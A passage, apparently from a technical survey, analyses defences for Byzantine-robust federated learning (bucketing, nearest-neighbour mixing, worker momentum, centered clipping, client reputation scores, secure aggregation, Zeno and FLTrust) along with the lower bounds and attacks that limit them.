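Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a remedy that works with any aggregation rule. In each round, the server randomly divides the clients into groups of at most s, which they call buckets, and averages the updates within each bucket. It then applies the median, Krum or another rule to the bucket averages.

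With the 21 clients above and s = 2, the server forms ten pairs and leaves one client alone. A pair that contains a +1 and a −1 averages 0. The median of the 11 bucket averages is 0 in all but about one in 1,400 random groupings, and 0 is much closer than +1 to the true mean of 0.05. In general, averaging s honest updates divides the variance between buckets by s, so each bucket is more representative of the whole federation.

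Bucketing lets one malicious client spoil its whole bucket. With 25 clients, five of them malicious, pairs give 13 buckets, of which the attackers can control up to five, or 38%. Groups of three give nine buckets, and the attackers may then control a majority. The server therefore cannot keep increasing the bucket size s to deal with more varied data. Bucketing adds almost no computation, and with pairs it reduces the number of distances Krum must compute from 300 to 78.

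The table gives accuracy on the sorted data. The two tests used different digit mixes and training lengths, so only figures within the same test are comparable.

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, pairs | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
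| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

Grouping updates in pairs helped every robust rule, but none fully caught up with plain averaging. Centered clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result from a starting guess, matched plain averaging without an attack and came within about a point of it under the mimic attack. The proof for Krum with bucketing covers fewer cases than these experiments. It requires that fewer than a quarter of the buckets be malicious, so with 20% malicious clients it allows only groups of one, which means no bucketing.

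### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing for its random grouping. It reduces the variance on average, but an unlucky draw can leave the malicious clients in a strong position, and this randomness remains even if every client sends an exact gradient. Their own method, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. The server replaces each update xᵢ with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including xᵢ itself:

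yᵢ = (sum of the n − f updates nearest to xᵢ) / (n − f).

It then applies an ordinary robust rule to the mixed updates y₁ to yₙ.

Suppose the server expects up to four malicious clients among the 21. Mixing then replaces each update with the average of the 17 updates nearest to it. For a client that sent +1, these are all 11 +1s and six of the −1s, which average 0.29. For a client that sent −1, they are all ten −1s and seven of the +1s, which average −0.18. The median is now 0.29 instead of +1. Mixing has less effect when the server expects more attackers, because each average includes fewer updates from the other group. If the server expected up to nine, the median would be 0.83.

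Allouah and colleagues proved that a rule with robustness coefficient κ has a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f) after mixing. This is a large improvement if few clients are malicious. With ten among 1,000, the limit for Krum falls from about 6.1 to 0.57. With ten among 50, the new limit is higher than the old one, so the support for mixing comes from experiments rather than the proof.

The main test used very uneven MNIST data, 17 clients (four of them malicious) and five kinds of attack, including the mimic attack. The table shows each aggregation rule's lowest accuracy across the five attacks. Plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy with no malicious clients.

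| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

The median and the trimmed mean have identical scores after bucketing. Pairing 17 clients leaves nine buckets, and a trimmed mean that must allow for four bad buckets removes four values from each end, which leaves only the median.

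Mixing did not always help. Against the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone but 81.3% after mixing. The best worst-case result, 79.0%, is still 19 points below training without attackers. Mixing also needs an estimate of f, and its running time grows with the square of the number of clients, as Krum's does. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that methods with optimal guarantees have often relied in practice on an extra step that shortens long updates before aggregation. They found that a fixed length limit gives inconsistent results and can reduce robustness.

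### The error that no rule can avoid

Better mixing cannot remove the error entirely. Suppose 100 clients train a one-parameter model, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between w and its best value. The best value is 0 for 90 clients and 1 for the other ten. If those ten are malicious, the right model is w = 0. If they are honest and ten of the other 90 are malicious, the right model is the average of 80 zeros and ten ones, about 0.11. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses is off by at least 0.055 in at least one of them. More training rounds or more examples per client would not help.

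Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. If a share δ of the clients may be malicious and the honest variance of exact gradients can be as large as G², then for any training method there are cases in which the squared length of the final gradient is at least

a constant × δG².

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing both reach this limit up to a constant factor, as long as δ is not too close to one half. The limit is proportional to both quantities, so a federation with few attackers but varied data across clients can have the same unavoidable error as one with many attackers but more uniform data.

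The proof uses clients whose best models conflict. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that large neural networks can often fit every client's data at once. In that case all the honest gradients shrink to zero together as training approaches a good model, and an attacker's update stands out more and more. They prove that training then reaches a point where the gradient is zero, if the honest variance is at most B² times the squared length of the average gradient and

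B² < 1/(60cδ)

where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and 20% malicious clients, B² must be below 1/12. A typical honest gradient could then differ from the average gradient by at most 29% of the average's length, which clients with one digit each are unlikely to satisfy early in training. Their measurements did show B² falling as they made the network larger.

This solution works for differences in experience but not for differences in taste. A large model can learn 0s from one client and 9s from another because the two tasks do not conflict. But if two clients label the same image differently, no single model can satisfy both.

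### The cost of protection when nobody attacks

A rule that guards against t malicious clients may ignore up to t honest ones with unusual data, even when nobody attacks.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that a rule's worst-case error when no clients are malicious increases with the number of malicious clients, t, that it can tolerate. With no malicious clients, the smallest possible κ is t/(n − t), which is Chen and colleagues' bound with f = 0. The geometric median has a larger κ of 1, whatever the number of clients.

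Chen and colleagues show that the loss carries over to the trained model. Their proof covers attackers who behave exactly like honest clients, so the defence causes all the damage. Even without an attack, the squared length of the final gradient can be as large as tG²/(n − t). This is 0.01G² for a large federation that guards against 1% of its clients, and 0.43G² for ten hospitals that guard against three. Most of the damage falls on the hospitals with the most unusual patients.

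Tripathi and colleagues ran some of their CIFAR-10 tests without an attack. In these runs, the geometric median averaged 57.8% accuracy over the training rounds, the trimmed mean 55.2%, Multi-Krum 51.7%, the median 48.0%, Bulyan 39.0% and Krum 26.8%. When two of the ten clients trained on false labels, each figure changed by less than two points, so the choice of rule mattered far more than this attack. They did not test plain averaging, so the results do not show how much accuracy even the best rule lost compared with it. They attribute Krum's weakness to honest updates that form several separate groups. Krum may switch between groups from round to round, or choose an attacker positioned in the middle.

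*Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves that plain averaging has a smaller error than leading robust rules when attackers can only corrupt their training labels and the clients' data differ enough. A client with false labels still computes a real gradient, so its influence on the average is limited, while a robust rule may discard honest clients with unusual data. The result does not apply when clients can send arbitrary numbers, since one such client can set the average to any value.

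### Separate scores and separate models

Rating sites can avoid much of this conflict by giving different users different scores. Zhang and Cohen propose that a site store each buyer's ratings and use them to judge how far that buyer should trust each other rater. The private reputation of a rater is based on sellers that both people have rated. If N of their ratings form comparable pairs and A of those pairs agree, it is

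(A + 1) / (N + 2).

The public reputation uses the same formula, but counts how often the rater agreed with the majority. The site then combines them:

trust = w × private reputation + (1 − w) × public reputation.

The weight w is N divided by the number of pairs needed for a reliable private estimate, capped at 1. That number is ln(2/(1 − γ))/(2ε²), where ε is the error the buyer will accept and γ is the required confidence. With ε = 0.25 and γ = 0.8, it is 19 pairs.

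In one of Zhang and Cohen's examples, a buyer has 15 pairs of comparable ratings with each of two raters. The first rater always agrees with the buyer and the second never does, so their private reputations are 0.94 and 0.06. Most other raters side with the second, so the public reputations are 0.04 and 0.96. With a weight of w = 15/19 on private reputation, the buyer's trust is 0.75 in the first rater and 0.25 in the second. A filter using only public reputation would have almost ignored the only rater who shared the buyer's view.

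Zhang and Cohen present this as a case where most raters are dishonest, but the arithmetic is the same if most are honest but have different tastes, so the site doesn't have to decide which is true. A buyer who had always agreed with the second rater would trust that rater at about 0.95, and both buyers would get a useful score from the same ratings.

In a simulation with 80 other raters, 48 of them dishonest, the combined method still gave less trust to a rater who lied more often. The public reputation alone gave liars more trust once they lied in over 60% of their ratings. But the protection requires enough shared history. If the buyer in the example accepts an error of only 0.1, the formula requires 115 pairs, and w falls to 0.13. Trust in the first rater is then 0.16 and in the second 0.84, so the majority decides. A new buyer with no ratings depends entirely on the majority.

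Personalised federated learning gives each client its own model. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024), a client minimises a mixture of its own loss and the federation's, and a number λ sets the degree of collaboration. At λ = 0 the client learns alone, and at λ = 1 it adopts the shared model.

A simple calculation shows how attackers affect the best choice of λ. Suppose a client's own data give an estimate of one parameter with an expected squared error of 1, and the federation's value has a squared distance of D from the client's best value. If the client takes a weighted average of the two and the errors are independent, the expected squared error is

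(1 − λ)² + λ²D

which is smallest at λ = 1/(1 + D). If D is 0.25, the best λ is 0.8 and the error is 0.2, a large gain over learning alone. Suppose attackers then move the shared value so that D is 4. The best λ is now 0.2, and the error is 0.8. A client that still adopted the shared model in full would have an error of 4, much worse than if it had never joined.

In the general analysis, too, clients should collaborate less as honest gradients differ more and the number of attackers grows. In most realistic cases with attackers, full collaboration is not the best choice, and a client with a simple enough task often does better learning alone.

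Clustered federated learning trains one model for each group of similar clients. In the example with 21 clients, one model would move by +1 and the other by −1, and neither group's clients would be outliers in their own cluster. But attackers can take over a smaller group more easily. Five malicious clients are 20% of a federation of 25, but if they all imitate a minority of four honest clients, they become the majority of that cluster. Similarly, if only a few honest raters on a site hold a minority opinion, a small number of unfair raters can outnumber them.

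In *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025), each client keeps updating its choice of collaborators during training, based on how similar their gradients are, instead of staying in a fixed cluster. The buyer in Zhang and Cohen's system chooses raters in much the same way. The paper suggests that adaptive collaboration also makes training more robust to adversarial clients. However, its theory relies on comparing true gradients, while real clients have only noisy estimates. It also assumes that every client takes part in every round, which cannot be guaranteed when the clients are phones.

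## Tracking each client over time

A server that applies the median or Krum compares the updates of one round and keeps no record of who sent what. Attackers who stay within the variance of honest updates depend on this, because in any single round the bias they add looks like sampling noise. Noise changes direction from round to round, but the bias must keep the same direction to do damage. A server can use this difference if it links each client's updates across rounds.

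### The error that remains without a history

In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved that a server that does not track each client across rounds cannot always reach the best model, however long it trains. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names separately in each round. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median all have this property. SpectralKrum does too, even though it stores its last 50 results, because shuffling the names would not change those results.

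For any such method there is a training problem on which the final loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

a constant × δσ²/μ.

The number μ measures how sharply the loss curves. At a distance r from its lowest point, the loss is at least μr²/2 above its minimum. In the one-parameter example with three clients, μ is 1 and the best value of w is 3. Malicious clients who add 0.1 to every averaged update hold the model at 3.2. If μ were 0.1, the honest clients' updates would be a tenth as large at the same distance from 3, so the model would settle at 5 and the extra loss would grow from 0.02 to 0.2.

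The proof compares two federations that look the same to a server that ignores which client sent which gradient. Suppose each has 100 clients who train one parameter w. In the all-honest federation, a client's gradient is usually μw, but with a 5% chance it is μw − 4.47σ. The average gradient is then μw − 0.22σ, so the best value of w is 0.22σ/μ. In the attacked federation, 70 honest clients always compute μw, so the best value is 0. The other 30 clients are malicious. In each round about five of them send μw − 4.47σ and the rest send μw, with the number varying as it would by chance in the all-honest federation. The server receives the same collection of values either way, so it returns the same model, which is wrong by at least 0.11σ/μ in at least one of the federations. More rounds don't reduce this error because they only bring more of the same data.

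The attackers need enough accounts to match even an unusually large number of outliers, so the theorem requires δn, the number of malicious clients, to be at least 4(1 + log t) for t rounds. Thirty malicious clients are enough for about 665 rounds.

A server that records which client sent each update can easily tell the two federations apart. After 100 rounds, each client in the all-honest federation has sent about five outliers. In the attacked one, 70 clients have sent none and the other 30 have sent about 17 each. Without these records, the server is like an auction site that has deleted its raters' names and cannot tell a seller who occasionally disappoints everyone from a seller with a few persistent enemies.

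### Worker momentum

The simplest way to use history leaves the record with the clients. Under worker momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

mᵢ ← (1 − β) · gᵢ + β · mᵢ

where gᵢ is the new gradient and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Sampling noise partly cancels in the average, but a steady push does not.

If each honest client sends a plain average of its last ten gradients, the standard deviation of honest values falls from σ to σ/√10, or about 0.32σ. When 24 of 50 clients collude against the median, the largest shift they can hide falls in proportion, from 1.43σ to 0.45σ. If they kept sending a shift of 1.43σ, they would be 4.5 of the new standard deviations from the honest mean, a distance an honest client exceeds about three times in a million. The colluders don't have to average their own gradients, but the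 values they send must fit within the narrower spread to stay hidden.

| What honest clients send | Honest standard deviation | Largest hidden shift, 24 of 50 colluding | Error no filter can rule out, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest gradient | 1.00σ | 1.43σ | 0.32σ |
| Plain average of ten | 0.32σ | 0.45σ | 0.10σ |
| Running average, β = 0.9 | 0.23σ | 0.33σ | 0.07σ |
| Running average, β = 0.99 | 0.07σ | 0.10σ | 0.02σ |

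A longer average also contains older gradients, which clients computed for earlier versions of the model, so the server must take smaller steps to keep them relevant. Karimireddy and colleagues lengthen the average and shorten the steps together as the planned number of rounds T grows. They prove that the squared length of the gradient, averaged over training, then shrinks in proportion to

σ · √((1/n + δ)/T)

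when the server combines the averages with a suitable robust rule. This goes to zero as T grows, unlike the error in the theorem above. Malicious clients still slow training down. With 50 clients, 20% of them malicious, 1/n + δ is 0.22 instead of 0.02, so the same accuracy takes about eleven times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

The proof assumes that honest clients draw their data from one source, and momentum does not reduce heterogeneity.

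### Centered clipping

The same paper pairs momentum with an aggregation rule called centered clipping. The server starts from a guess v, normally the result of the previous round. It measures how far each client's message xᵢ lies from v, shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to exactly that length, and adds the average of the differences to v:

v ← v + (1/n) · sum of (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

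No client can move the result by more than τ/n. In the Krum example, five honest clients average (2.4, 1.6) and two malicious ones send (−3, −2) and (−30, −20). If the previous result was (2, 1.5) and τ is 3, the server leaves the honest updates' differences from the previous result unchanged and shortens both malicious differences to length 3, so sending (−30, −20) does hardly more harm than sending (−3, −2). The new result is (1.58, 1.09), which is 0.97 from the honest mean, while the plain average, (−3, −2), is 6.5 away.

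The formal guarantee is weak. It holds only when at most 10% of clients are malicious, and it allows a squared error as large as 4,000δρ², where δ is the fraction of malicious clients and ρ² is the typical squared distance between two honest messages. With 5% malicious clients, the result could be about 14 times as far from the honest mean as honest messages are from one another. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to make the constants small, so the bound shows that the squared error is at most proportional to δ but gives little indication of its size.

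Karimireddy and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Each client used only 32 images per gradient, which makes honest gradients noisy and attacks harder to detect. Without momentum, every robust rule, including centered clipping, lost considerable accuracy under the camouflaged attack of Baruch and colleagues. Momentum generally helped all the rules. Centered clipping did best in almost every test, and with momentum it came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers under both the camouflaged and inner-product attacks.

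The paper gives conflicting numbers of attackers. Its main text lists five malicious clients in most tests and 11 in the inner-product test, while the appendix lists 11 in every test and a camouflage shift of 1.06σ. The formula of Baruch and colleagues gives a shift of about 1.07σ for 11 attackers and 0.25σ for five, so the camouflage test probably used 11. Either way, the attackers' share was well above the 10% that the proof covers.

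### When only some clients take part

Momentum relies on the server receiving updates from the same clients in every round, but a federation normally samples only a few clients each time. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random. Malicious clients then form a majority in about one round in 250, and no rule that uses only those ten updates can withstand this. A training run of 1,000 rounds would almost certainly include at least one such round.

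*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) has the server store the last running average it received from every client. In each round, the server applies the robust rule to all n averages, using fresh ones from the sampled clients and stored ones from the rest, so malicious clients never make up a larger share of the inputs than of the whole federation. The server also multiplies the stored averages by 1 − αp in every round, where α is the weight of a new gradient and p is each client's probability of taking part. If both are 0.1, a stored average halves in about 69 rounds. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with 20% malicious clients and 10% participation, this method reached the best accuracy where existing ones failed.

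The server has to store n × d numbers, which is feasible for 100 clients and a small model. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, it would be infeasible and also pointless, because a server that drew 1,000 phones per round would select a given phone only about once in a million rounds. Histories are useful when clients participate often.

### TRAVOS and scores for raters

Reputation research began to keep explicit records of raters long before federated learning existed. TRAVOS, a trust model that Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, judges an adviser by what happened to the buyer after the adviser's earlier opinions. Suppose an adviser now puts a seller's chance of good service at 0.9. The buyer looks up earlier occasions when this adviser gave an opinion between 0.8 and 1, and counts how many of the buyer's own purchases then went well. From that count the buyer computes the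 probability ρ that the true success rate behind such opinions lies between 0.8 and 1. The buyer then pulls the opinion towards 0.5, the value that stands for ignorance:

adjusted opinion = 0.5 + ρ · (opinion − 0.5).

If nine of ten such purchases went well, ρ is about 0.68 and the adjusted opinion is 0.77. If only three went well, ρ is practically zero and the opinion becomes 0.5, so the adviser has no influence. TRAVOS also widens the opinion's margin of error in the same proportion. Like iCLUB, it relies on the buyer's own experience rather than an honest majority, so it helps little when the buyer has made few purchases.

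A federated server has no such experience, so most client scores rely on agreement with the other clients or on a shared test set.

### Following two clients through a beta score

In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, which uses a test set, at least three evaluators check each update on separate parts of the public benchmark, and the majority decides between pass and fail. The score then follows the beta formula with fading. Each client has a count of passes a and a count of failures b, both starting at 1, and after each round

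a ← 0.95a + 1 if the update passed, otherwise 0.95a

b ← 0.95b + 1 if the update failed, otherwise 0.95b

score = a / (a + b).

Suppose an honest client fails once in five rounds, through an unlucky batch of data, and a malicious client passes twice.

| Round | Honest client | Score | Malicious client | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| 1 | pass | 0.67 | pass | 0.67 |
| 2 | pass | 0.76 | fail | 0.49 |
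| 3 | fail | 0.59 | fail | 0.39 |
| 4 | pass | 0.67 | pass | 0.50 |
| 5 | pass | 0.72 | fail | 0.42 |

The server averages the updates, weighting each by the client's score times its number of examples. After five rounds the malicious client still has 58% of the honest client's weight if both hold the same number of examples. In a deployment on 1,000 machines, the scores of reliable and unreliable clients separated after about 50 rounds, with reliable ones above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. The unreliable machines failed 40% of the time, which should give a long-run score of about 0.6 under the formula, so the verdicts must have been harsher than the failure rate suggests.

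In the long run, a client's expected score equals its pass rate. A malicious client that passes 80% of the time ends up with an expected score of 0.8, whatever it does in the other rounds. The aggregate is still a weighted average, so even a client with a low score can set the outcome by sending a large enough update. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* relies on a vote by the participants on the new model to catch this.

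With 20% malicious clients and the camouflaged attack, the system reached 67.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Krum 58.4%. Both figures come from single runs.

### Scores based on agreement

Other systems need no test set. Chu, Garcia-Recuero and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Sensitive Topic Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, train a browser extension to recognise web pages on sensitive subjects such as health or religion. For each parameter, the server fits a line through the clients' sorted values, flags values far from it, and replaces them with the median. It then counts the client's accepted values P and rejected values N over all parameters and computes

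score = (κP + Wa) / (κP + ηN + W).

The weights κ and η add up to 1, and η is larger so that a rejection counts more than an acceptance. W is normally 2, and a is the score of a client with no history. The formula comes from subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With κ = 0.3, η = 0.7 and a = 0.5, a client with 900 accepted values and 100 rejected ones scores 0.79. The final score is an average over recent rounds, with the most weight on the latest.

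Because every parameter supplies an observation, one round gives the server far more evidence than an auction site gets from a single sale. In simulations by Chu and colleagues, which used models of only 20 parameters, a single attack lowered a client's score by at least 25%. Clients that kept attacking mostly ended with scores below 0.5, about half those of honest clients.

Harsh penalties also hurt honest clients with something new to report. Chu and colleagues point out that robust rules tend to discard the first clients who label a new subject. A classifier trained before the pandemic recognised only 53% of pages about COVID-19 as health pages. Their own detection method still compares each value with the others, and they acknowledge that heavier penalties slow learning and lighter ones let in more error.

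The same tension affects Bouchiha and Blanc's crowdsourced scheme of August 2026, where a client's score rises when the filter accepts its update. The filter mixes each update with its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours with good scores, and then applies Multi-Krum. In tests with uneven data and 20 clients, six of them malicious, it caught at least 96% of backdoor updates but rejected 23% to 26% of honest ones. Part of this comes from the filter's quota, since plain Multi-Krum, set to keep 13 of 20 updates, rejected 35% of them even when nobody attacked. The version with scores rejected 19% in that case.

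Bouchiha and Blanc report final scores of about 0.81 for honest clients and 0.09 for malicious ones, from a simulation that draws each round's verdict at random with the measured error rates. This spreads mistakes evenly, so every honest client is rejected in about a quarter of rounds and its score recovers. If the filter rejected the same quarter of honest clients every time because their data are unusual, the error rate would be the same, but those clients would score near zero. The earlier results on heterogeneity suggest that real mistakes fall at least partly on the same clients.

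### Attacks on the scores

An attacker can earn a good score before attacking. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* calls this tactic reputation farming and leaves its analysis to later work. Under the beta formula with fading of 0.95, a client that passes 50 rounds in a row has a score above 0.99. If it then attacks every round and the evaluators always catch it, its score still takes 13 rounds to fall below 0.5. With faster fading of 0.8, even a perfect record falls below 0.5 after four failures, but two unlucky rounds lower an honest client's score by about a third instead of a tenth.

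Bouchiha and Blanc tested a backdoor that began only after 30 or 60 rounds of good behaviour. The backdoor succeeded on about 10% of images, which is chance with ten classes, and the filter caught at least 98% of the malicious updates. Multi-Krum, which keeps no scores, limited the backdoor to the same success rate, so the test does not show that the scores added protection.

Attackers can also alternate between good and bad behaviour. FLARE, the reputation system of Younesi and colleagues, starts each client at 0.5, adds 0.05 after a round of good behaviour and subtracts 0.15 after a suspicious one. A client that attacks in one round out of four therefore keeps the same score on average. In the paper's adaptive attack, clients attack in 30% of rounds, which lowers their scores by 0.1 every ten rounds if the server notices every attack. FLARE also lowers its trust threshold by 0.05 for every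 10% of clients flagged, to avoid excluding too many during an attack, so colluders could use a few accounts for crude attacks that get flagged and make it easier for the rest to stay trusted.

These calculations depend on the server detecting malicious clients. Younesi and colleagues measured detection by the F1 score, which is 1 when a system flags every malicious client and no honest one. Against the camouflaged attack, FLARE scored 0.86 on MNIST, but 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on a set of street-number photographs. The loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.49 without an attack to 3.85 under this attack.

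Scores of this kind can't detect a slow drift, even when the checks work as designed. Suppose the server passes any value within 2σ of the mean. An honest client passes about 95% of the time, and a malicious one that always adds 0.5σ passes about 93% of the time, so their scores will stay nearly equal throughout training. But the malicious client's average over 100 rounds is 0.5σ from the mean, five times the standard deviation of an honest average. A pass/fail result discards the size and direction of each deviation, which worker momentum accumulates. One of FLARE's measures compares each client with its own past updates, so a client that always drifts the same way will look consistent.

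Scores can also give attackers a way to remove honest clients. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2021) scores a client by the cosine between its update and the aggregate, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The new score is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the cosine. The server weights updates by score and permanently removes any client whose score falls below 1/(3n).

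Suppose ten clients start with scores of 0.1 each, so the limit is 0.033, and one honest client with unusual data sends an update 80 degrees from the aggregate. Its cosine is 0.17. If attackers turn the aggregate another ten degrees away, the cosine becomes zero and the client's score shrinks by 5% per round, falling below the limit within 22 rounds. Without that client's influence, the aggregate turns further. *Fair and Robust Federated Learning Under Byzantines* (Azz, 2024) describes an attack on this mechanism that shifts parts of the aggregate slowly, so that the attackers stay in the federation. It also describes simple attacks that take reputation from honest clients until the server removes them. The attack was easier with few participants. Replacing the weighted average with a robust rule protected against it, so this system needed the filter as well as the score.

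### Whitewashing, Sybil identities and FoolsGold

Every method in this section assumes that a name refers to the same party in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if a different group of clients could be malicious in each round, their lower bound would apply to all methods, including those that use a history. They suggest registering participants in advance, perhaps with identification. That is practical for hospitals, but it removes the anonymity that McMahan and colleagues saw as an advantage of federated learning.

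Where anyone can join, a client benefits from whitewashing when newcomers start with a higher score than its own. In the table above, the malicious client has a score of 0.42 after five rounds and would have 0.50 under a new name. A starting score of zero would remove this incentive, but honest newcomers would then have no weight with which to prove themselves. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* keeps the starting score at 0.5 and bars new identities from coordinating rounds and from important votes for 100 cycles.

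It also tested 300 Sybil identities against 1,000 honest machines. The participants' votes on new models, weighted by score, were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% when every new identity had to solve a computing puzzle. If the Sybil identities have scores of 0.5 and the honest machines 0.85, the attacker holds 15% of the voting weight instead of the 23% it would have with equal votes, but it could make up the difference by adding more identities.

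Chu and colleagues describe FoolsGold, a defence by Fung and colleagues, as reducing the weight of clients that repeatedly send nearly indistinguishable updates and keeping the weight of those whose updates are distinct. Krum, by contrast, favours updates with close neighbours. In a simplified version of FoolsGold, a client's weight is one minus its highest cosine with any other client, computed on the sums of their past updates. A hundred Sybil accounts with pairwise cosines of 0.99 would each get a weight of 0.01, so together they would count as much as one fully trusted client, and adding more similar accounts would gain an attacker little.

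Heterogeneity weakens most robust rules but helps FoolsGold, because honest clients with different data are easy to tell from copies. The method works poorly when honest clients hold similar data and so resemble one another. It also cannot detect a malicious client acting alone, because there are no copies to compare, and, like PRODIGY, it penalises an honest client that others copy.

### Secure aggregation

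A server that tracks clients must see what each of them sends. Many federations try to prevent this because an update can reveal something about the client's data. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the protocol Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

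Suppose that, among the three clients whose updates were 1, 1.5 and 2, the first and second share the number 7, the first and third share −3, and the second and third share 5. In each pair, the client named first adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. The first sends 1 + 7 − 3 = 5, the second sends 1.5 − 7 + 5 = −0.5, and the third sends 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. The server adds these and gets 4.5, the correct total, although none of the three messages resembles the client's update. The full protocol draws the masks so that each message alone looks completely random, and it can recover the total when some clients drop out.

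Under secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' updates, so it can compute the plain mean and little else. It cannot sort the values for a median, measure the distances for Krum or give any client a score. Secure aggregation therefore tends to leave a federation with the mean, which a single malicious client can control, and it also hides which client is responsible.

Under secure aggregation, clients can still compute their own momentum, but the server cannot apply the robust rule that would benefit from it. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a single step of centered clipping as compatible with secure aggregation. Every client can know the starting point v, so each could shorten its update's difference from v before masking it. A malicious client would skip this step unless the protocol made clients prove that their hidden updates were short enough.

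Younesi and colleagues protect privacy differently, by having each client add random noise to its update before sending it. The server then scores the noisy updates. The noise increases the variance among honest updates, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

A server can also apply secure aggregation within small random groups and compare the group averages, much as bucketing does. It can then build a record of each client without seeing any individual update. Suppose five of 100 clients are malicious, the groups have five members, and one malicious member always makes a group's average look wrong. A malicious client's group looks wrong every round, while an honest client's group looks wrong in about 19% of rounds, so their records differ clearly after a few dozen rounds. This works for crude attacks, but a camouflaged update is even harder to spot once the server has averaged it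 with four honest ones.

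## Testing contributions directly, and training open to anyone

The median, Krum and most client scores compare clients with one another, so they fail once enough clients are malicious. A server with some trusted examples can instead test each update on those examples. This gives it first-hand experience to weigh against other people's reports, as the buyer has in iCLUB and TRAVOS. Several groups now use such tests to train large language models with help from strangers, when nobody knows what share of the participants is honest.

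### Zeno and FLTrust

Zeno is a rule by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, whose inner-product attack broke the median and Krum. It scores an update by how much it improves the model on trusted examples. In each round the server draws a small batch of these examples and computes

score(u) = L(w) − L(w + u) − ρ‖u‖²

where w is the current model, u is the client's update and L is the loss on the batch. The last term, with a small constant ρ, lowers the score of long updates, which can do more harm if the batch happens to be misleading. The server drops the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

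If six malicious clients that all send −1 join the three honest clients whose first updates were +1, +1.5 and +2, the median of the nine updates is −1, and Krum also returns −1. If the loss on the trusted examples is half the squared distance between w and 3, and ρ = 0.1, the honest updates score 2.4, 3.15 and 3.6, and the malicious ones score −3.6. When b is 6, the server averages the three honest updates and moves the model by 1.5, as it would have done without the attackers. When b is 5, the average includes one malicious update, and the model moves by 0.875.

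FLTrust compares updates by direction instead of loss. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes how the server trains on its own small clean dataset and uses the resulting update as a reference. A client's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. The server also rescales every update to the length of the reference, so a client gains nothing by sending a longer one.

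In both methods, an update's score depends only on the update and the server's own data. If a bad update fails the test, a hundred copies of it also fail, whereas under Krum the copies would improve one another's scores. The number of malicious clients still matters when their updates pass. Suppose five honest clients match FLTrust's reference exactly and 20 malicious clients all send the same update, 60 degrees away from it. Each malicious client has a weight of 0.5, so together they have 10 of the 15 units of weight and turn the result by 41 degrees.

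Kritharakis and colleagues' method needs only one honest client per round. The server measures the loss of every client's model on its trusted data, uses k-means to split the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the models in the low-loss group. They explain the idea with a simpler version that keeps only the model with the lowest measured loss. That loss is no higher than the measured loss of the best honest model, whatever the other clients send. If measured and true loss never differ by more than ε, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2ε above that of the best honest model.

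The argument depends on a trusted server whose examples resemble the data the model is for. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that the server and all clients draw their data from the same or nearly the same source. If the server's examples are all in English, an honest phone whose owner types in Portuguese will do badly on the test, so the server's data play the role that the majority plays in Krum. The split into two groups also has the k-means weakness that Auror needed a threshold to guard against.

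In experiments with ten clients on three image datasets, the loss test beat the plain mean, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Multi-Krum. The attackers used false labels, reversed signs or random noise, and each acted alone, so the experiments did not test camouflaged updates.

### Gauntlet

A loss test is much better suited to pre-training a language model, when it learns to predict ordinary text, than to a federation of hospitals. The text is public, so the server can draw test examples from the same source as the clients and has no privacy reason to avoid inspecting individual updates.

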